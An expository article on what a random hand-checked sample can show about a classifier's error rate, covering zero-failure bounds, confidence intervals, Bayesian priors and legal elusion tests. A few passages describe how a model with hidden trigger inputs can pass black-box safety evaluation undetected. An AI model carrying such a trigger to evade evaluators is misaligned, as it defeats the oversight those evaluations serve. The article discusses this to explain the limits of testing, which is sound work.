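# Checking a classifier by hand on a sample, and what that can guarantee

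## What a hand check of a classifier can be asked to show

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed set, such as "harmful" or "harmless". Before relying on a classifier, people commonly check it by hand, which means that a person reads an input and the classifier's label and decides whether the label is right. If the person picks the inputs at random, the results can put a limit on how often the classifier errs in the population the inputs came from. The results cannot by themselves show that the classifier never errs.

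*Accelerating Discovery* (2025) describes a typical check. Its researchers used a large language model to screen 8,482 candidate sources for a literature review, then drew a representative sample of 368, the size a standard formula gives for 95% confidence and a five-point margin of error. The model voted on all 368, and each of three researchers judged 73 or 74. They reported 96% agreement between the model's votes and their own. Many researchers ask for less checking than this. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling data with language models in computational social science and found that a large fraction recommend the practice without rigorous validation, while only eight argue against it.

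### The running example and its terms

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, 10,000 of them harmful. Its classifier flags 10,000 messages, of which 9,000 are harmful and 1,000 are not. The other 990,000 go through, including 1,000 harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 989,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

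A harmful input that the classifier passes as harmless is a miss, or false negative. A harmless input that it flags is a false alarm, or false positive. Here there are 1,000 of each. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags. Both are 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. The overall error rate of 0.2% (2,000 mistakes in 1,000,000 messages) looks much better because there are 99 harmless messages for every harmful one, and the classifier gets nearly all the harmless ones right. A program that flagged nothing would have an error rate of only 1%, but its recall would be zero.

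A classifier's error rate depends on both the classifier and the source of its inputs. The input space is every input the classifier could receive, including those nobody ever sends. The input distribution is how often each input turns up in a given setting. The error rate is the probability that the classifier is wrong on an input drawn from a stated distribution. In this example, the input is drawn from the million messages, with each equally likely. If half the messages had been harmful, the same classifier, with the same recall and the same share of harmless messages wrongly flagged, would have had an error rate of about 5%.

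The person doing the hand check doesn't know any of these totals. If they read 100 messages picked at random from the million, they have about an 82% chance of finding no mistakes, even though the million messages contain 2,000.

### Three claims that a clean sample might support

Suppose the reviewer finds no labelling errors among the 100 messages. The narrowest conclusion is that the classifier labelled those 100 messages correctly. If the reviewer judged them correctly, this conclusion is certain and requires no statistics.

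A broader conclusion is that the classifier errs on at most some small share of the million. This is an average-case claim, meaning a claim about how often the classifier errs under a stated distribution. Supporting it requires a random sample and some arithmetic to compute a confidence bound, which is a limit produced by a method that is wrong at most a stated share of the time.

The broadest claim is the worst-case claim, that the classifier makes no errors on any input in a stated set. The set might be the million messages, or every text anyone could type.

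People who check a sample can easily start making claims about the whole population without noticing. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced in its *New Report* (2026), is meant to prevent this in evaluations of AI models. It separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and the two are calculated differently. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, the confidence intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they had to account for which questions happened to be in the test. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the fixed test but not across the wider universe. The same distinction applies to the 96% in *Accelerating Discovery*, which is a fact about the sources the researchers judged, an estimate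 for the 8,482, and only weak evidence about a search on another topic.

Going from a failure rate to a worst-case claim is a different kind of step, and one that software engineers have long argued about. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, complained that people confuse a low failure rate with correctness, which they define as right behaviour on every possible demand. A correct program has a failure rate of zero under any distribution of inputs, but a program with a failure rate of zero under one distribution can still fail on inputs that never occur in it.

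If a program is known to be imperfect and fails with probability *θ* on each independent use, its chance of getting through *T* uses without a failure is (1 − *θ*)^*T*. How good a given failure rate is therefore depends on *T*. Bertolino and Strigini compare a nuclear plant's protection system, called on about 60 times in its life, with a flight-critical system on a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, the protection system has a 94% chance of never failing. Even at the far lower rate of one in ten million, the airliner system has only about a 70% chance. In the running example, an error rate of 0.2% leaves a 13.5% chance that 1,000 randomly drawn messages all get the right label.

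A worst-case claim is useful even though most possible inputs will never arrive, because nobody knows in advance which ones will. *Notes on Structured Programming*, by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), gives the example of a machine at his university with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but its users required all of them to be correct for the same reason.

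A classifier that filters harmful messages also faces senders who want it to fail. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot separate the choice of inputs from the choice of method. An engineer has to decide whether a guarantee should cover only naturally occurring inputs or also arbitrary and malicious ones. They thought testing on natural inputs was enough for traditional uses of machine learning, but not for security.

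A worst-case claim does not replace an average-case one, though. Bertolino and Strigini point out that being 99% confident a program is perfect gives no idea how badly it behaves if it isn't. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket went into service with a defect that was certain to lose the mission, and a single realistic test would have shown that something was wrong.

### Why outputs alone cannot establish the worst-case claim

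A text classifier has too many possible inputs for people to check them all. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^200, or about 10^940, texts exactly 200 tokens long. A billion reviewers who each checked a billion texts a second for a billion years would get through roughly 3 × 10^34. Most of the texts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^900 made sense, 10^40 would remain.

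A reviewer who sees only a classifier's outputs, and leaves some inputs unchecked, cannot establish that it never errs. The number of inputs does not by itself explain this, since people make sound general claims about infinitely many numbers. Let *f* be the classifier, and let *S* be the set of inputs that the reviewer has checked and found to be labelled correctly. Pick any input *x* outside *S*, and let *g* be a function that gives the wrong label on *x* and the same label as *f* on every other input. The two functions agree on *S*, so the reviewer would have seen the same labels when checking *g*. Any rule that lets the reviewer conclude "this classifier never errs" from the outputs of *f* on *S* therefore also leads to that conclusion about *g*, where it is false.

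Suppose a classifier assigns one of two labels to each string of three bits, so there are eight possible inputs. A reviewer checks six of them and finds all six labels right. Each of the other two inputs could have either label, so four functions fit what the reviewer has seen, and only one of them is right on all eight inputs. In general, with two labels, *N* possible inputs and *n* distinct inputs checked, 2^(*N* − *n*) functions fit, and only one of them is right on every input.

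Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove the same thing about software that guards AI agents against misuse. If two defences behave identically in every interaction up to some limit and differ after it, an evaluator who observes only interactions up to that limit must give both the same verdict, even if one is safe and the other is not.

The checked outputs fit *f* and *g* equally well. The argument shows that *g* is possible, but not how likely it is. It is fair to object that *g* is contrived, because a classifier that fails on one arbitrary text and nowhere else would be a strange result of any normal training process. That objection rests on what people know about how classifiers are made, not on the checked outputs.

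The hidden difference can also involve more than one input. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a safe model and an unsafe one that behave alike except on a set of "trigger" inputs. If a random draw from the evaluation data lands in that set with probability *ε*, then *m* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *ε*)^*m*. If *ε* is one in 100,000 and *m* is 1,000, the draws all miss with probability 99%, and the evaluator then has the same evidence about both models. Choosing the inputs deliberately does not solve this problem in the worst case. Srivastava shows that when the trigger set is scattered at random through the input space, the probability that any of *m* chosen queries hits it is at most *mε*.

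Dijkstra made the general point, which programmers still repeat, that program testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". He wrote this in the *Notes* of August 1969, as a corollary to the discussion of the multiplier, and said a shorter version at a NATO conference on software engineering that October.

The remark is about the worst-case claim, though people sometimes apply it more broadly. Goodfellow and Papernot, who quote the spoken version, add that testing gives only a lower bound on failures, since an engineer who has found *n* failing inputs knows only that there are at least *n*. This is true of the number of failing inputs in the whole input space, but a hand check is still worth doing because a random sample gives an upper bound on the failure rate under a stated distribution.

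### Two ways round the argument

The argument depends on there being an unchecked input, so one way to avoid it is to check every input. This is practical more often than Dijkstra's example suggests. His multiplier accepted 2^54 pairs of numbers, about 1.8 × 10^16, and he estimated that trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second it would take about seven months, and the work is easy to split among many machines. A classifier whose only input is a form with a dozen yes-or-no boxes has 4,096 possible inputs, and one person could check them all. In the running example, a large team could read all 1,000,000 messages, and finding no mistakes would prove a worst-case claim about those messages. Faster machines or larger teams would not make it practical to check all 10^940 possible texts.

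The other way is to know something about the function besides its outputs. Suppose a bank's classifier should flag every payment above $10,000, in whole dollars, and an engineer has read the code and seen that it only compares the amount with one fixed limit. Then two checks are enough. If the classifier passes a payment of $10,000 and flags one of $10,001, its limit is in the right place, so it is right about every other amount too. If the engineer didn't know that the classifier uses a single limit, the same two checks would not show whether it flags a payment of $50,000.

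Dijkstra argued that one could not establish a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, examining only its inputs and outputs. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), he proposed studying the internal structure until it is clear that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". Reasoning then replaces testing for the vast majority of inputs, and in the limit it becomes a proof that needs no test cases.

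Others at the NATO conference gave tests a larger role. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare thought tests could supply the base cases of a proof by induction, which would then extend the result to all other data. Alan Perlis, an American pioneer of programming languages, thought that a number of well-chosen test cases would "exhaust the testing problem", and that the difficulty was finding them. He meant this as an alternative to proving the algorithm correct. But a tester can't know that the cases are the right ones without knowing which other inputs the program treats the same way, and outputs alone don't show that.

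Sometimes the extra knowledge is an assumption. Black-box checking is a technique for testing devices and network software. A program sends sequences of inputs to a system, builds a state diagram that reproduces the responses, and compares the diagram with a list of requirements. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) write in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* that one can never be sure such a diagram is correct without strong assumptions, such as a limit on the system's number of states. They call these assumptions typically unrealistic, so they use the technique to find bugs quickly. On systems simple enough to learn completely, it found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed by an approach that waits for the full diagram before comparing it with the requirements.

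For a neural network, the extra knowledge would have to come from white-box access, which means examining the weights and internal workings as well as the inputs and outputs. Srivastava shows that an evaluator with a sufficiently accurate probe for the hidden trigger can estimate the risk in deployment from a feasible number of samples, though the result is still an estimate of a rate. Unlike the black-box evaluator, this evaluator is also allowed to draw samples from the deployment setting, so access to the weights does not fully explain the improvement.

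## From a random sample to a bound on the error rate

A reviewer can put a limit on a classifier's error rate by comparing the number of errors in a sample with the number that chance would produce at various error rates. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the classifier works.

### How many errors a random sample contains

Let *p* be the classifier's error rate under the distribution in question, and suppose the reviewer checks *n* inputs drawn at random from it. Each check finds an error with probability *p*. The probability of finding exactly *k* errors is

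C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* checks are the errors. This is the binomial distribution, which also gives the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin.

In the running example *p* is 0.2%, so a random sample of 1,000 messages contains two errors on average. About 13.5% of such samples contain none, 27% contain one, 27% contain two, 18% contain three, and 14% contain four or more. The reviewer, who knows *k* but not *p*, has to reason in the other direction.

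The formula holds only if four conditions are met. The sample has to be drawn at random from the distribution that the claim is about, so the first 1,000 messages in a queue won't do. The classifier has to stay the same throughout, because a sample that spans an update doesn't measure the error rate of either version. The reviewer has to judge every item correctly, because any error they miss counts as a correct label. And the checks have to be independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probability of an error in the next.

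Independence is easy to lose without noticing. Suppose the reviewer draws 100 conversations at random and reads ten messages from each. If the classifier tends to get whole conversations right or wrong, each additional message from the same conversation adds little information. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per group and *ρ* is the correlation between items in the same group. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent checks. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 1,000 messages are equivalent to about 526 independent checks. If the classifier gets each conversation either all right or all wrong, they are equivalent to 100.

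Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a language model on school mathematics problems, many of which share a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Confidence intervals that treated the problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases. With ten templates, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 51% of the time.

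A reviewer can avoid the problem by drawing the 1,000 messages one at a time, at random, from the whole million. Each draw is then independent of the others, even if many of the messages are related. Where labels depend on one another, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends sampling larger units, such as a whole image instead of one box drawn on it.

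### When the sample contains no errors

If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1,000 checks and an error rate of 1%, only about one sample in 23,000 would have no errors, so finding none is strong evidence against a rate that high. At 0.1%, 37% of samples would have no errors, so finding none is weak evidence against that rate.

The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which a clean sample would have less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the zero-failure bound:

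*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 1,000 checks, *p* is 0.299%. Taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This shortcut is called the "rule of three".

The shortcut is accurate enough for nearly all purposes. With only 20 checks, it gives a limit of 15%, while the exact limit is 14%. For a newborn screening programme that had produced no false alarms in about 13,000 results, *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives a limit of 3/13,000 by the shortcut and 2.9954/13,000 exactly.

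The running example began with a clean sample of 100 messages, which therefore supports a limit of about 3%, or 30,000 errors in the million. A clean sample of 1,000 would lower the limit to about 3,000, compared with the true number of 2,000.

The rule is well known in medicine, where people often report that a bad outcome has not yet occurred. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their keyhole operations. None of the published series he examined reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

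A limit like this is sometimes used as if it were an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that uses 3/*n* to assign a frequency to some side effects not seen in a drug's trials but discovered after it went on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is.

The same equation also gives the number of checks, *n*, that a reviewer needs for a good chance of finding at least one error. If the error rate is *e* and the reviewer will accept a chance *h* of seeing no errors, then (1 − *e*)^*n* = *h*, which gives *n* ≈ ln(1/*h*)/*e*. The logarithm is about 3.0 for a 95% chance of finding an error and 4.6 for a 99% chance. At the running example's error rate of 0.2%, the reviewer needs about 1,500 checks for a 95% chance and 2,300 for a 99% chance. Halving the error rate doubles the number of checks, so very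 rare errors take many checks to find this way.

### When the sample contains some errors

Suppose the reviewer finds two errors in 1,000 messages, the average number for the running example. The Clopper-Pearson method, from 1934, extends the zero-failure argument to this case and gives both an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit, about 0.72%, is the error rate at which two or fewer errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit, about 0.02%, is the rate at which two or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it.

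This interval splits the 5% between its two ends. A reviewer who cares only about the upper limit can put all 5% there, which lowers that limit from 0.72% to 0.63%. The zero-failure bound is already one-sided. Splitting the 5% there too would raise the bound for a clean sample of 1,000 from 0.30% to 0.37%.

Other methods give quite different answers for the same 1,000 messages:

| Method | No errors: one-sided 95% upper limit | Two errors: two-sided 95% interval |
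|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 0.30% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| Textbook normal interval | 0% | −0.08% to 0.48% |
| Wilson | 0.27% | 0.05% to 0.73% |
| Hoeffding | 3.9% | 0% to 4.5% |

Most introductory courses teach the normal interval, which is the observed error rate, *p̂*, plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). The square root is meant to estimate how much the observed rate varies from sample to sample, but it is calculated from the observed rate itself. If the sample contains no errors, *p̂* is zero, so the estimated variation is also zero and the interval shrinks to a point. With two errors in a sample of 1,000, the observed rate is 0.2% and the square root is about 0.14%. Multiplying the square root by 1.96 gives 0.28%, so the interval extends below zero.

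In the running example, an interval labelled 95% would contain the true rate in only 86% of samples of 1,000. Nearly all the samples where the interval misses the true rate are the 13.5% with no errors. People are also most likely to vouch for the classifier after seeing a sample with no errors.

A larger sample doesn't reliably fix this. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. The figure climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 checks, then falls to 79.2% at 592. At 591 checks, a sample with exactly one error gives an interval that reaches just past 0.5%, but at 592 it stops just short. About 15% of samples have exactly one error, and the interval now misses the true rate in all of them. Textbooks often advise using the interval only when the expected number of errors is at least five.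 Brown and colleagues showed that even with this rule and very large samples, the share of intervals that contain the true rate can fall to 87.5% or lower.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate *p* rather than the observed rate. The interval contains every *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*. Candidates just above zero have a nonzero standard error, so the interval doesn't shrink to a single point even when the sample contains no errors. In the running example, Wilson's interval contains the true rate in just under 95% of samples, and the exact interval does so in about 98%.

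Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, is common in the theory of machine learning. For a sample of size *n*, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the observed rate by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*nt*²). For a sample of 1,000 with no errors, this gives a limit of 3.9%, 13 times the exact limit of 0.30%. The inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1, including partial marks, so it allows for as much variation as such scores could have, which is far more than a classifier that is nearly always right has. The Hoeffding limit also shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so a reviewer would need about 166,000 checks with no errors to bring it down to 0.30%.

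Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several of these methods for small AI evaluations. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal interval for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 sets of answers for each at test lengths of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates variation by resampling the data, also fell short. It can't help when a sample has no errors, because every resample will have none either. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one did well at every length. On a real 20-question test of tool use, the normal method gave some models intervals of zero width and others intervals that went below 0% or above 100%.

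The 92.5% overstates how well the normal interval would work for a hand check of a good classifier, because few of the simulated accuracies were close to 100%, where the method is at its worst. For 100 messages from the running example, the interval has zero width 82% of the time, so it contains the true rate in at most 18% of samples.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval over the exact one, which they consider too wide in practice. Klie and colleagues recommend the exact interval because they think it is better to check slightly too many items than too few. Klie and colleagues' argument seems better for someone who wants to vouch for a classifier. Brown and colleagues, who also favour Wilson's interval for small samples, note that its success rate drops sharply when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1, and good classifiers have error rates very close to 0. In the table's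 example, Wilson's one-sided limit after a clean sample is 0.27%, but a classifier with an error rate of 0.28% would produce a clean sample 6% of the time.

Sometimes the lower limit is the useful one. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) checked 160 items from each of four public datasets for wrong labels. In one dataset, 16.9% of the sampled labels were wrong, and the exact method gave a lower limit of 11.6% for the whole dataset. That limit is high enough to show that the dataset has a problem, even though its true error rate remains uncertain.

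A reviewer may only need to decide whether to accept the classifier. Requiring a sample with no errors is a harsh test, since the classifier in the running example would fail it 86.5% of the time with 1,000 messages. Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method that the US military first used to judge deliveries of equipment. The reviewer chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then works out how many items to check and how many errors to allow. Suppose they want to accept a classifier with a 0.1% error rate at least 95% of the time, and one with a 0.5% error rate at most 5% of the time. They can check about 1,830 messages and accept the classifier if they find four errors or fewer. In Klie and colleagues' comparisons, acceptance sampling needed up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval.

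### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true error rate, the exact upper limit falls below it in at most 5% of samples. If the true rate is 0.31%, about 4.5% of samples of 1,000 contain no errors, and a reviewer who draws one will report a limit of 0.30%, which is too low. If the true rate is 0.2%, the limit is never too low, because even a sample with no errors gives 0.30%.

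A clean sample does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 0.30%. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 classifiers on 1,000 random inputs each. Ten of the classifiers are perfect, and the other 990 have an error rate of 0.4%. All ten perfect classifiers produce clean samples, and so do about 18 of the others, by luck. The auditor reports a limit of 0.30% for these roughly 28 classifiers, and the limit is wrong for about 18 of them. The method still meets its 95% guarantee, because it gave a wrong limit for only about 18 of the 1,000 classifiers checked.

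Scientifically Sound's *Common misinterpretations of statistical tests* (2016) points out that a future estimate usually has much less than a 95% chance of falling inside a given 95% interval. People also misread the interval as a range that will contain 95% of future estimates. Two errors in a sample of 1,000 give an interval of 0.02% to 0.72%. If the true rate is 0.2%, about 14% of further samples of that size will have error rates outside that range, mostly because they contain no errors. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, think such misreadings persist partly because no interpretation of these ideas is "at once simple, intuitive, correct, and foolproof".

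The 5% applies to the whole procedure, so it also depends on what the reviewer would have done with a different result. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 0.4%, and the reviewer discards any sample that contains an error and draws another, up to ten samples in total. The chance of getting a clean sample, and so of reporting a limit of 0.30%, rises from under 2% to about 17%. The stated confidence holds if the reviewer fixes the sample size beforehand and reports the result whatever it is.

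### Bayesian bounds and their starting point

To find the probability that the error rate is below some figure, a reviewer has to say how likely each possible rate was before the check. Statisticians call this distribution the prior. Bayes' rule combines it with the sample to give a new distribution, the posterior.

The usual prior for an error rate is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It behaves as if the reviewer had already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* checks. After *k* errors in *n* real checks, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*).

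The Beta(1, 1) prior treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 1,000 checks with no errors, it gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.30%, almost exactly the zero-failure bound. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice for people who want to assume as little as possible, and it gives 0.19%. Both figures are valid, and they differ because a sample with no errors provides little information about how close to zero the rate is, so the result depends heavily on the prior.

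Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that no prior is really neutral when the sample contains no failures. Both priors above put half their probability on error rates over 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a product in use. Their example is a new dye for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, compared with 15 in 10,000 for the old dye. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, while a prior centred on the old dye's record gives 0.11%.

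Past experience can also raise the limit. If earlier versions of a classifier made five errors in 1,000 checks, and the reviewer gives that record full weight, the 95% limit after 1,000 checks of the new version with no errors is about 0.46%.

Bowyer and colleagues instead use the even prior, so that the test results alone determine the interval. When they simulated models whose true accuracies clustered in a narrow range, contrary to that prior, the Bayesian intervals were somewhat too wide on small tests, but this excess width shrank as the tests grew. That is reassuring for tests with a fair number of both right and wrong answers, but Winkler and colleagues' objection is about samples with no failures.

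A full posterior is also safer than a single limit when the error rate feeds into another calculation. The newborn screening programme that had seen no false alarms in 13,000 results then produced its first positive, for the daughter of one of the researchers. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. Smith and colleagues calculated that the chance she had it would be 1.7% if the false-alarm rate were at the rule-of-three limit. If the rate were zero, the chance would be 100%. Winkler and colleagues used the average of a posterior distribution instead and got 5.3%. Using the highest plausible false-alarm rate made the disorder seem less likely, so it was not the cautious choice here.

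A beta prior also gives no probability to an error rate of exactly zero, so no number of clean checks can make perfection probable under it. To reach that conclusion, a reviewer has to give perfection some probability at the outset. Suppose they start at 50%. Then 1,000 clean checks raise the probability of perfection to 99.9% if they think an imperfect classifier is equally likely to have any error rate, but only to about 52% if they think it would err once in 10,000 inputs.

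### Why the size of the population hardly matters

None of the formulas so far includes the population size, though people often feel that 1,000 checks must be too few for a million messages. The chance that a randomly drawn message is an error equals the share of errors in the population, whatever the population's size.

Strictly, the binomial distribution assumes that the reviewer could draw the same message twice. Reviewers normally don't check a message again, so each draw slightly changes what is left. The hypergeometric distribution allows for this. If an archive holds *N* messages with *K* errors among them, the chance that *n* different messages contain none of the errors is C(*N* − *K*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*). The largest *K* for which this chance is at least 5% gives the zero-failure bound for the archive. With 1,000 clean checks it comes out as follows:

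| Messages in the archive | Most errors not ruled out | Share of the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2,989 | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 297 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 28 | 0.28% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.20% |
| 1,100 | 1 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The correction starts to matter when the sample is a sizeable part of the archive. Klie and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb, which is to use the binomial only if the sample is less than a tenth of the population. People who label data in small batches often check a larger share than that. For smaller shares, the correction has little effect. The standard formula for a five-point margin gives 385 checks for a population of unlimited size, and correcting for the 8,482 literature sources screened in *Accelerating Discovery* reduced that only to 368.

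Ignoring the correction can make predictions inaccurate when the pool is small. In Qiu's mathematics problems, the textbook design effect predicted that drawing from ten templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured figure was 3.5. The 100-template draw used much of the pool, including 30 of the 40 templates at one difficulty level, so its scores varied less than the formula predicted. A prediction that included the correction was almost exactly right.

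The correction applies only to claims about the archive. If the claim is about next month's messages, the archive is just a sample of what the service receives, so the reviewer should use the binomial figure no matter how much of the archive they have read.

Checking can establish that a closed archive contains no errors, but only if the reviewer checks nearly every message. If an archive of a million messages contains one error, a random sample of *n* messages misses it with probability 1 − *n*/1,000,000. To be 95% confident that the archive contains no errors, a reviewer has to check at least 950,000 messages and find every label right, and to be certain, they have to check all million.

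## Which outputs to check: flagged, unflagged and weighted samples

A bound from a random sample applies only to the collection the reviewer drew from. A classifier splits its inputs into two collections, flagged and unflagged, and each can contain only one kind of mistake. All the false alarms are among the flagged items and all the misses are among the unflagged ones. In the running example there are 1,000 of each, but the false alarms make up a tenth of the flagged messages and the misses only about a thousandth of the unflagged messages. The same amount of reading therefore finds very different things in different places:

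| 1,000 random checks among | False alarms expected | Misses expected | What the sample estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 100 | 0 | Precision |
| Unflagged messages | 0 | 1 | Number of misses |
| All messages | 1 | 1 | Error rate |

### Reading only the flagged items

People who check a filter often start with the messages it flagged, because there are fewer of them and somebody may complain that a message was flagged.

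Suppose a reviewer draws 500 of the 10,000 flagged messages at random and finds that 450 are harmful. The exact 95% interval for precision is 87.0% to 92.5%, which puts the number of false alarms among the 10,000 between about 750 and 1,300.

A sample of flagged messages contains no information about misses. Suppose the classifiers at two services flag the same 10,000 messages, of which 9,000 are harmful. One classifier misses 1,000 harmful messages and the other misses 91,000, so their recall is 90% and 9%. A reviewer who reads 500 flagged messages from one of the services can't tell which one they came from.

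A team that relies on such checks can make its classifier worse without noticing. Most classifiers score each input and flag those above a threshold. Suppose the team raises the threshold, and the classifier now flags only 5,000 messages, of which 4,950 are harmful. Precision rises to 99%, while recall falls to 49.5%.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have a standard way to check unflagged documents, called an elusion test. In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the case, often from an archive too large for anyone to read. Search terms or a classifier pick out the likely ones, and the other side wants to know what was missed. In the test, a reviewer reads a random sample of the remaining documents, which lawyers call the discard pile or null set. The elusion rate is the share of the discard pile that is relevant.

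The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about neck-worn cooling fans in which the two sides were "bitterly divided" over the plaintiff's emails. A court-appointed special master worked with the parties on an order requiring the plaintiff to redo part of its production and run an elusion test.

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, shows how to estimate recall by sampling the documents a search discarded. Reviewers read 1,078 of about 100,000 discarded documents and find three relevant ones. The 95% interval for the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is 0.06% to 0.81%, so the discard pile probably holds between 60 and 810 relevant documents. The search had already found about 4,000, so recall is probably between 83% and 99%.

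The conversion to recall matters because an elusion rate, like an overall error rate, nearly always looks small when relevant items are rare.

A reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged messages from the running example has about a 36% chance of finding no miss. If they find none, the zero-failure bound is 0.299% of the 990,000 unflagged messages, or about 2,960 misses. If the reviewer also knows that 9,000 of the flagged messages are harmful, recall could be as low as 9,000/(9,000 + 2,960), or 75%. Knowing the flagged messages only from a sample would make little difference, since the 500 checks above already put the number of harmful ones between about 8,700 and 9,250.

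A tighter limit takes far more reading. To show that there are at most 100 misses, the reviewer must check about 29,700 unflagged outputs, or 3% of the pile, and find no misses. Even if the classifier had only ten misses, a sample of that size would include at least one of them about a quarter of the time.

The reviewer could instead estimate recall directly by sampling from the whole million messages and counting how many of the harmful ones the classifier had flagged. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten harmful messages. If the classifier flagged nine of them, the exact 95% interval for recall is 55% to almost 100%. To estimate a recall of around 90% to within five points, the reviewer needs about 140 harmful messages, which takes about 14,000 checks. An elusion sample reaches the same margin with about 12,300 checks if the reviewer already knows what is in the flagged pile. The saving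 is small because most of the uncertainty is about the harmful messages the classifier missed.

Legal teams often review documents in rounds, with a program re-ranking the remaining documents after each round, so they also have to decide when to stop. Stopping at the first clean elusion test weakens the guarantee, as does redrawing a sample until one comes out clean. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) point out that most stopping rules for this kind of review have no valid statistical guarantee, which has discouraged their use in some legal settings. They derive sample-based rules that do have one. They also show that exceeding the recall target, which earlier evaluations had treated as harmless or even desirable, is a major source of excess cost.

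Teams also have to decide what belongs in the null set. Sidley reports a definition that includes both the documents that no search term matched and the matching documents that the producing side read and judged irrelevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* treats these as separate groups and argues that an elusion sample alone is inadequate validation. It recommends sampling from the null set, from the documents people coded as relevant and from those they read and rejected. A test that leaves out the rejected documents can't find relevant ones that reviewers rejected by mistake. A messaging service has the same problem if its staff review flagged messages and release some of them. If they release a harmful message by mistake, the service has missed it, even though the classifier caught it.

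### Uneven samples and how to weight them

Most unflagged messages are plainly harmless, so a reviewer who samples them evenly spends nearly all of their time on easy cases. The reviewer can use the classifier's scores to choose better places to look. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged messages scored just below the threshold and include 900 of the misses. The other 950,000 include the remaining 100. In stratified sampling, a reviewer divides a population into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Here the reviewer checks 500 messages from each group.

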